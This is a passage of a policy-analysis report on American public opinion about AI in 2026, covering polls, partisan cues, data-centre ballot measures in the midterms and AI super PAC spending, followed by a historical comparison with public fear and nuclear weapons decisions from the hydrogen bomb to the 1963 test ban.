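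Warnings had little room to raise support for regulation because most people already favored it. In September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first. More than two-thirds of voters already supported the Sanders-Casar bill in a poll that Common Dreams reported days before Amodei's essay.

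All of these polls predate METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They measure reactions to executives' claims that AI was accelerating, before an outside evaluator had confirmed it.

### What else could have moved opinion

Even a clear rise in September would have been hard to attribute to warnings about self-improvement. Amodei's essay combined those warnings with the Hugging Face break-in, which is easier to understand. The break-in had been public for weeks, and Hawley's investigation had put it back in the news. An Anthropic employee had also resigned over safety days before the essay. In its release, Quinnipiac introduces its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and does not mention self-improvement.

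The midterm campaign was also under way, and candidates were arguing about AI because of data centres. Local opposition to these was strong long before September. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs, the most common reason. A person angry about an electricity bill may well tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. The campaign could therefore have raised concern about AI through these disputes even if no one had read Amodei.

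On 18 September, after the same week of warnings, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Britain had no midterms and Trump is not its president, so if worry rose there at the same time as in the United States, American politics cannot be the whole explanation. This is only a partial check, because "increasingly" could describe a rise that began months earlier, as it did in the United States, and Britons had also heard about Hugging Face.

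A cleaner test would randomly split a sample in two, give one half a short, accurate description of AI systems building better AI systems and the other half a description of the break-in, and ask both what they want governments to do. The pollster would then interview the same people a month later to see whether any difference had lasted.

### How people take positions from politicians

An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician or public figure from which people take their own position. The political scientist John Zaller explained how such cues work in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People pick up arguments from the news, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and form their answers to pollsters from the rest. A message changes someone's opinion only if that person both receives it and accepts it, so

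P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

People who follow politics closely are more likely to hear a message, but they are also better at recognising whose side it comes from. Suppose 80 of 100 Republicans who follow politics hear a warning about AI, as do 20 of 100 who don't. If half of those who hear it accept it, the warning persuades 40 attentive Republicans and 10 inattentive ones. Now suppose Trump calls the warning a conspiracy. The 80 attentive Republicans who heard the warning hear this too, and only 8 of them still accept the warning. Most inattentive Republicans never hear Trump's reply, so nearly 10 remain persuaded.

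Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties supported the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives supported it more than less-informed ones did. When liberal leaders turned against it, well-informed liberals followed them, but well-informed conservatives did not. The theory predicts that if party leaders come to disagree about AI, their voters will too, starting with those who pay most attention.

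People take cues from politicians they trust, so those cues may be weaker on AI, where many people trust neither party. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own was better equipped to handle AI. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of it. If Republicans and people who lean Republican are about two-fifths of adults, at least a fifth of that group did not approve.

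Leaving out a speaker's name can show how much it affects people's answers. In its June poll, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV, without naming him. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed at similar rates. YouGov suggests that the pope's ideas about AI divide people less than his papacy does. A fuller test would also show the statements with his name attached. Pollsters could test Amodei's proposal the same way, randomly assigning respondents to see it attributed to Amodei, to Trump or to nobody.

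### Did the parties move apart?

Democrats and Republicans disagree on some questions about AI, but they mostly agree on keeping it under control. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the parties were within a few points of each other on several control measures. In late September, after Trump's remark, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that human control should be a high priority for the government.

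Questions about alarm, regulation and pace produce larger gaps, including the one on regulation that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found.

| Answer | Pollster and date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March | 49% | 28% | 21 |
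| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, early May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The partisan gaps on concern and regulation were already more than 20 points in the spring, so the September warnings did not create them. The parties differ as much in how strongly they hold their views as in which side they take. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

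Opinion on the pace of AI development may have changed. Excluding people with no opinion, as AP-NORC in effect does, YouGov's late-spring figures were 77% of Democrats and about 70% of Republicans, a gap of about 8 points. By late September, the Democratic figure was almost the same, at 76%, but the Republican figure was 54%. If Republicans were following Trump, who had just argued publicly against slowing down, one would expect a drop among them alone.

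Sampling error is unlikely to explain the apparent widening of the gap between the parties. If each party made up two-fifths of AP-NORC's sample, the margin of error on its 22-point gap is about 6 points. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability panel, and Republicans who join an opt-in panel may differ from other Republicans. AP-NORC also asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have prompted some people to judge the president's record. The gap on pace has therefore probably widened, but confirming this would require asking the same panel the same question before and after 12 September.

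YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a longer series, with the advantage that it comes from one pollster. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. In 2023, support for a pause on AI research also did not vary with political identity, although Democrats were already more favourable to a federal regulator.

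Over those three years, the warnings grew louder and AI became far more capable, yet conservatives as a group were no more concerned than before. Elite cues are one explanation. Another is that people become gloomier about many things when the other party holds the presidency. Trump's return to office in January 2025 would then have raised concern among liberals whatever politicians said about AI. The first and last figures alone are not enough to tell whether liberal concern rose mainly after the inauguration, after the break-in or gradually throughout.

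Republicans also have their own reasons to resist a slowdown. In AP-NORC's poll, they were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China. The need to compete with those countries is Trump's main argument against slowing down. A Republican who held that view before Trump voiced it isn't following a cue, though hearing it from Trump may bring it to mind when they answer a poll.

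This combination affects what Congress could pass. A Republican who wants AI under human control, but no longer thinks it is moving too fast, could support mandatory safety tests and still oppose any limit on how fast AI advances. Hawley and Bannon gave such voters a way to support limits without siding with Democrats, but they were two people arguing against the president.

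## Did AI move votes in the 2026 US elections?

AI probably decided few votes for Congress in November 2026. Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, mattered more. Opponents won nearly every local vote on them, and candidates across the country campaigned against them. Democrats, who did most of that campaigning, took both houses of Congress by wide margins, but many voters were already angry about prices and President Trump.

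### Where AI ranked among voters' reasons

Pollsters asked voters about AI, but mainly about data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares election-day surveys by NBC News, CBS News and the Associated Press, and lists no question about whether AI should slow down. The surveys give some idea of how much the subject mattered to voters, but not of how many wanted AI to slow down.

NBC's exit poll asked about AI and data centres in a single item, which 23% of voters called a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called a major one. The result therefore doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of superintelligence. The AP Voter Poll, which according to PBS News surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, asked only about AI data centres, and about a quarter of voters called them crucial. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said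 Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that roughly half said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption.

Two polls that measured what mattered most to voters produced much lower figures. OpenAI paid for one, in which TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election. Cygnal, a Republican firm, conducted the other. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, described the result at a Newsweek event, which Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

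| Survey | Measure | AI or data centres | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor | 56% | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89%, Iran war 74%, immigration enforcement 73% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial factor | About 25% | Cost of living and corruption, about 50% each |
| TrueDot | Most important issue | 3% | 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% | Last on the list |

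The low figures for AI are probably due more to the polls' format than to their sponsors, since polls that allow only one choice had produced equally low figures before the election. Still, OpenAI would presumably welcome evidence that data centres lost politicians few votes, and so might a Republican pollster after a heavy defeat.

TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. NBC's 56% is close to TrueDot's higher figure, so a similar filter might have cut it to about a third. The filter would presumably have lowered the figures for other issues too, so AI's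 place in the ranking is better evidence than the percentage.

Trump was a bigger factor than AI. About four in ten voters said in the AP Voter Poll that they cast their vote for Congress to oppose him, and about as many said he was not a factor. About three in ten named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue, according to PBS News.

### What the local measures decided

The elections website Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Lundry, who ran his own tracker, counted 46 wins for restriction out of 47. The median winning share was about 77%.

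The measures differed widely in what they decided. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, decided about particular sites. Their council had changed the zoning of some 546 rural acres in February to allow data centres there. Residents gathered enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the vote may have blocked a project that was no longer going ahead. The vote still means the next developer would need a new rezoning.

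Other places in Ohio set general rules. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Twenty-five megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes, and far less than the largest AI sites use. Seven measures in Maine were moratoriums on construction. The votes in five Illinois townships were advisory, so officials may ignore them.

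All the binding measures are local vetoes. None of them limits what a company may do with the computers it already has or those it builds in another county.

The voters were also few and unrepresentative. About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, compared with more than 100 million in the previous midterms. They were unrepresentative because a measure usually reaches the ballot where somebody has proposed a data centre or residents have organised against one. But opposition was also widespread nationally. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC also reported 76%, but the two networks have traditionally shared an exit poll, so both figures may come from the same survey.

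Support for restrictions was higher when the ballot text named data centres, averaging 76%, compared with 64% when it did not. Support averaged 51% across five measures that only set procedures for approving large projects. One of the five was the restricting side's only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Some may have disliked the extra procedure and had no opinion on data centres.

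### Why opposing a data centre differs from wanting slower AI

Many people who oppose data centres are worried about their own town and bills. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Trapnell adds the large areas of land the centres occupy and the noise of their cooling systems and generators. PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also mentions property values. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power plants, using less water and building farther from houses, and still train its next model just as fast.

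Opposition to data centres depends heavily on their location, which would hardly matter to people who opposed them in order to slow AI. Lundry reports that when Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres in the country as a whole, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters (65 − 40) therefore opposed a data centre in their own town without opposing them nationally.

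Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement show the same difference, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% favoured a pause. But only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, so at least about a quarter wanted development to continue but would not support a data centre nearby.

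Still, the two attitudes are connected. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek event, thought broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. Buchanan had heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" and say that "nobody actually works" there. When told that data centres help run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that these already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

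For someone who feels that way, a ballot measure on a data centre may be the only way to vote on AI. TrueDot's results partly fit this, since 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. But people can feel ignored over a zoning decision without having a view on how fast laboratories should improve their models.

Local opposition could also slow AI without anyone intending it, if so many places refused data centres that companies ran short of computing power. Forty local votes are far too few to cause that, since Ohio alone has more than 200 data centres in operation.

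### What the AI money bought

Super PACs are groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

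The networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, so few people who saw them would have learned what the dispute was about. Avoiding AI would make sense if the donors mainly wanted friendly members of Congress. A group can help a candidate most by advertising on whatever voters care about, such as prices, and the winner will know who paid. Leading the Future also spent much of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could still earn goodwill.

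Candidates talked about the subject far more. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent over $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). By the end of the campaign the total was $311 million, with $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans, according to a memo reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The memo is by Climate Power, an advocacy group, and uses data from the same tracking firm as the NPR analysis. The two totals may not cover exactly the same races, and they include advertisements that mention data centres only in passing. Even so, the later total is about four times what the AI super PACs spent on everything.

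A few smaller groups did try to make AI policy itself an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties in four states over their positions on AI. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on AI, also in four states, and the two campaigns overlapped in Arizona.

In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most Republicans in the closest races who were backed by either the industry's network or the pro-safety network then lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans generally lost close races, including those backed by the pro-safety network, so the tally does not show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money.

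### Three races that tested the question

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

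The industry's network was outspent almost two to one, so its money cannot easily explain why its main target lost. Voters did not reject AI regulation either, since the winner also supported it. Someone who cared only about AI safety had a reason to like both candidates and could have chosen between them on housing or experience. The network could still claim credit for the defeat, which might discourage other state legislators from writing similar laws.

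The parties offered a clearer contrast in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, the most the industry spent on any competitive general-election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998. The nickname may have helped Andrews, and the industry's support for Graham may have made it more believable. But it tied Graham to unpopular data centers, and voters could like the attack without having any opinion about the speed of AI research.

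Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, was the candidate closest to the position that interests campaigners for a ban. He called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and he said AI was the most important issue going into election day. Unlike Bores, he took this position in a general election, where he needed votes from outside his party.

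Yet even this race was a poor test of whether the ban itself moved votes. El-Sayed linked AI to jobs and affordability, and he attacked his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, over political spending by Elon Musk, the campaign's largest donor. A voter might have supported him for any of these reasons, or because he was a Democrat. Still, a major-party nominee in a competitive state thought a ban on superintelligence was safe enough to campaign on.

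### Did AI cost candidates votes, or did a Democratic wave carry its critics?

Several commentators concluded that AI had hurt the candidates associated with it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority of voters said data centres were a top issue for them. Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

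Individual races offer some support. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. Lundry mentions a report of a memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres an anchor around Husted's neck. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres.

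Opinion also moved in the months before the vote. In October, half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Supporting data centres slightly helped a hypothetical candidate in January but hurt one by October. According to Climate Power's memo, neither party had an edge on data centres in August, but a post-election poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground districts.

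But NBC's exit polls found that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). Some voters may have trusted Democrats on data centres because they had already decided to vote for them. CBS News (2026) attributes the result largely to the economy. For the second election running, most voters said inflation was a hardship for them, and people who thought the economy was bad voted for the Democrats.

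CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found the same in Brown's race. That would happen even if data centres had changed nobody's vote. In a hypothetical electorate of 35 Democrats, 35 Republicans and 30 independents, suppose all partisans vote for their own party and independents split evenly. At the levels of opposition in the CBS exit poll, about 76 of these 100 voters would oppose a local data centre. About 42 of those 76, or 55%, would vote Democratic, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres.

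Republican voters are more informative, because their party loyalty conflicted with their view of data centres. Most of them opposed having one nearby, but CBS reports that they still predominantly voted Republican. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on local restrictions. These local votes gave many Republicans a way to reject a data centre while still supporting their party.

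The estimated effect depends on which poll is used. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, an issue that decided 3% of votes, the share in TrueDot's poll, would shift the winning margin by about 0.7 points. If it decided 23%, the share who told NBC it was crucial, the shift would be about 5.5 points, slightly more than Brown's lead in Ohio. The larger estimate is hard to believe because most people who called data centres crucial probably said the same of corruption or the cost of living, and would have voted the same way if data centres had not been an issue.

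The second reading therefore explains more of the national result. Data centres may have tipped a few close contests, particularly where a candidate became personally identified with them, but no published figure shows that they did. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned hard against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not, to see whether the first group gained more votes since 2024.

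Transformer, a publication about AI policy, similarly concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. That is true of the election as a whole, but not of Public First's biggest investment, which was in Bores.

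The Democrats' advantage on data centres may not extend to AI itself. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the two parties were almost level among the rest. Either party could still win over many of those who trust neither, but they have little reason so far to think that switching their vote would affect the pace of AI.

### What officials have done since

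Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance, which would mean that electoral pressure moved them, though he had not seen either campaign's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position was not enough to protect a candidate from the national swing.

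State governments have mostly responded to the complaints about power and bills. According to Climate Power, at least 14 sitting Democratic governors have acted or proposed rules to make data centres use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones have promised similar steps. The group wants Congress to do the same and give communities a say over projects. These measures would make computing more expensive or delay some construction, but none is aimed at slowing AI research. If they lowered electricity bills, some of the anger that helped AI's critics in 2026 might disappear.

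Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee's majority can order companies to produce documents and executives to testify without the president's agreement. For instance, a committee could ask Anthropic for the evidence of acceleration that the company redacted from METR's report. Hearings alone would not slow AI development, but they could make the acceleration more visible to voters.

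New AI laws would compete for attention with problems that voters consider more urgent. In October, about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). TrueDot found that 10% wanted Washington to prioritise data centres in 2027. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators may therefore find AI a popular target even though few people based their vote on it.

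In November, Representative Greg Casar called a ban on AI self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). This is the proposal most relevant to visible acceleration, and it is narrower than the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders introduced in September. The narrower ban would address the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion, while leaving companies free to improve their models by other means.

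Much would depend on how the law defined what it banned. A ban only on systems that design their successors with no human help would be easier to pass than a broader one, but it would have no immediate effect. Anthropic said in June that it had not yet achieved this. A ban on any AI that contributes to AI research would include the coding agents that the laboratories use every day. It would force a real slowdown, and the industry would have strong reasons to fight it.

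Either version would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Transformer wrote that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, but that Trump's signature remained an obstacle. Only weeks before the election, Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which would almost certainly require Republican votes. Those Republicans would be voting after an election in which most of their supporters opposed a data centre nearby but still voted Republican.

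## When did public fear restrain nuclear weapons?

Public fear helped end open-air nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1963, and it probably pushed Ronald Reagan towards arms talks in the 1980s. It did not stop the hydrogen bomb or the new missiles that NATO, the Western military alliance, placed in Europe. Americans feared the Soviet Union as well as the weapons, so many of them wanted both a treaty and more bombs.

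Soon after Hiroshima, some Americans evidently regretted the invention of the atomic bomb but did not want to stop producing it. Time reported a Gallup poll in which 55% of Americans still thought developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69% in September 1945. Yet 70% wanted the country to keep making atomic bombs, up from 61% in May 1946.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

A hydrogen bomb releases energy by fusing light atomic nuclei. In 1949 physicists expected one to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and American laboratories had been studying the idea slowly. That August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, decades earlier than President Harry Truman had expected, according to the Nuclear Museum. Some scientists and officials then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb first.

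Many of the government's advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, as Galison and Bernstein (1989) show in *In Any Light*. In October 1949, all eight scientists and engineers at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s advisory committee opposed it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did, and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed a mutual pledge not to develop it. They thought this would be safe even without inspectors, because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and others would probably detect the test. The AEC then split three to two against the weapon.

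The public knew nothing of this until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story after a senator accidentally mentioned the project on television. In response, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the project. The order silenced the best-informed opponents. Supporters who did not advise the government, such as the chemist Harold Urey, could still warn that the Soviet Union might build the bomb first and demand surrender.

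Most of the political pressure on Truman therefore came from people who wanted the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told him that one of its Democratic members was threatening to speak out in Congress unless he approved it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that an American one would reassure the public. Truman also learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic project, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He knew that many people would think this explained the Soviet atomic bomb, according to Oxford University Press (2013). Days later, on 31 January 1950, he approved work on the hydrogen bomb after a seven-minute meeting. Many members of the House of Representatives cheered the news.

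In a Gallup poll taken between 28 January and 2 February, 73% supported building the bomb and 18% did not, so the secrecy did not hide a majority against it. Galison and Bernstein do not quote that question, but they report that about half of the respondents wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. At least a fifth (73 + 49 − 100 = 22%) must therefore have supported the bomb and also wanted to try diplomacy before building it.

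*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a thesis that draws on more than 500 surveys about nuclear weapons and related issues, gives the wording of the question about an agreement. Before Truman's announcement, 49% told Gallup that the United States should make another attempt at a deal with Russia on atom bombs before trying to build a hydrogen bomb. Afterwards, 69% said it should try again to reach an agreement to control both atom and hydrogen bombs.

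Differences between the two questions could explain much of the 20-point rise, which Graham treats as a dramatic change of attitude in response to the announcement. Agreeing with the first question meant delaying the American bomb, while people could agree with the second and still expect work to continue. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of how many people would have accepted a delay.

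Some of the scientists blamed secrecy for their defeat. In a talk quoted at the front of *The Hell Bomb*, a popular book about the hydrogen bomb, former AEC commissioner Robert Bacher argued that voters need information to make intelligent decisions. An open debate might have won over more of the people who already wanted to try for an agreement. But opponents would have had to make their case just after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China, to a public already frightened of falling behind. Fear favoured acceleration in this case, though it was only one influence on Truman, who was inclined to approve the bomb anyway and trusted his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who recommended it.

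### Fallout and the test ban

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout drifted onto inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. An account published by the Future of Life Institute puts the number of people poisoned at several hundred, and describes Bravo as the public's first real look at a weapons programme that had already exploded three hydrogen devices.

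Fallout also reached people far from the test sites. One of its components, strontium-90, settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and found that the amount had risen as testing went on. Parents could object to this without understanding nuclear strategy. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, a national group against testing, had formed in 1957, and in 1961 tens of thousands of women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

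The polls that Graham collected show how little of this turned into opposition to American tests. The two Minnesota surveys covered only that state.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 (Gallup) | Call off the rest of the planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 (National Opinion Research Center) | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
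| April 1957 (Gallup) | Is there real danger from the fallout of tests now being done? | 52% yes |
| May 1958 (Minnesota) | Make the scheduled tests in the Pacific, or cancel them? | 62% make them, 24% cancel |
| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Views on the United States resuming tests after the Soviet Union did | 89% in support |

By 1957 a small majority believed that fallout was dangerous, but a year later most people in a Minnesota poll still wanted the tests to go ahead. One reason is that they thought the danger lay in the future. In November 1961, 61% of Americans did not think the air yet held enough radiation to be dangerous. They also distrusted the Soviet Union. In another Minnesota poll, in April 1957, 87% did not think the United States could count on the Soviets to stop testing if both countries agreed to stop.

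Support for ending nuclear tests was much higher when the question specified that all countries would stop. In March 1955, 15% of respondents wanted to stop testing in any case and 80% wanted to continue. Interviewers asked the 80% whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement to stop. Of these, 62% said yes, which is 50% of the whole sample (0.80 × 0.62). Adding the 15% brings support for a joint ban to 65%.

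Graham concludes that this support for a two-sided ban influenced the government more than fear of fallout did. In surveys from 1958 to 1963, only about 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a treaty. By some measures, the public also gave testing low priority. In 1959, no more than 3% named it as the country's most important problem, although in 1957, 60% had said they would be very interested in a news story about how atomic bombs affect people's health.

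The timing also supports this view. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected a test ban three months after Bravo, and did not seriously move towards one until 1957. In the 1956 election his Democratic opponent, Adlai Stevenson, proposed stopping tests of large hydrogen bombs. Stevenson emphasised fallout and often failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided and won 58% of the vote. He would probably have won without the issue, but most political reporters thought it had hurt Stevenson.

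Still, Graham may underrate fallout. A politician can feel pressure from an alarmed 15% if the other 85% have no strong view, and a national average doesn't measure how hard people are campaigning. The Eisenhower administration responded to worry about fallout by supporting scientific studies and later moving responsibility for radiation safety from the Atomic Energy Commission to a new council. Foreign opinion mattered too. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cited it as he became more favourable to a test ban, and much of the anger in Japan and elsewhere came from the Bravo test. It seems likely that fallout made testing a political issue, and that most Americans then judged any proposal to end testing by whether it would also bind the Soviet Union.

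Some of the other causes had little to do with the public. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large devices underground, so giving up open-air tests would harm the weapons programme less. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and a firm opponent of a test ban, left in 1958.

That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty, with each country depending on the others' restraint. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, then carried out about 50 tests in 60 days. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and open-air tests the following spring. A plurality of Americans had opposed open-air tests in November 1961, but by March clear majorities supported them. As in 1950, alarm at Soviet actions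 increased public support for weapons work.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the American and Soviet governments back to serious talks on a test ban. They could monitor open-air explosions from a distance, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union resisted. In May 1963, a private survey of the Senate found that a treaty covering all tests would fall ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Kennedy settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

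The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In August, 78% of Minnesotans polled thought the treaty would strengthen world peace, as did 56% of Iowans in October. Graham argues that such polls persuaded senators who opposed the treaty that they would gain nothing by fighting it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also secured concessions in return for their support, including a commitment to increase underground testing.

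The treaty removed the harm that had alarmed the public, and strontium-90 in children's teeth declined. It did much less to slow weapons programs. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about two-thirds of them after signing. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. France and China did not sign, and tested in the open air for years afterward. The ban did stop the three signatories from exploding the very largest bombs and studying the effects of high-altitude blasts.

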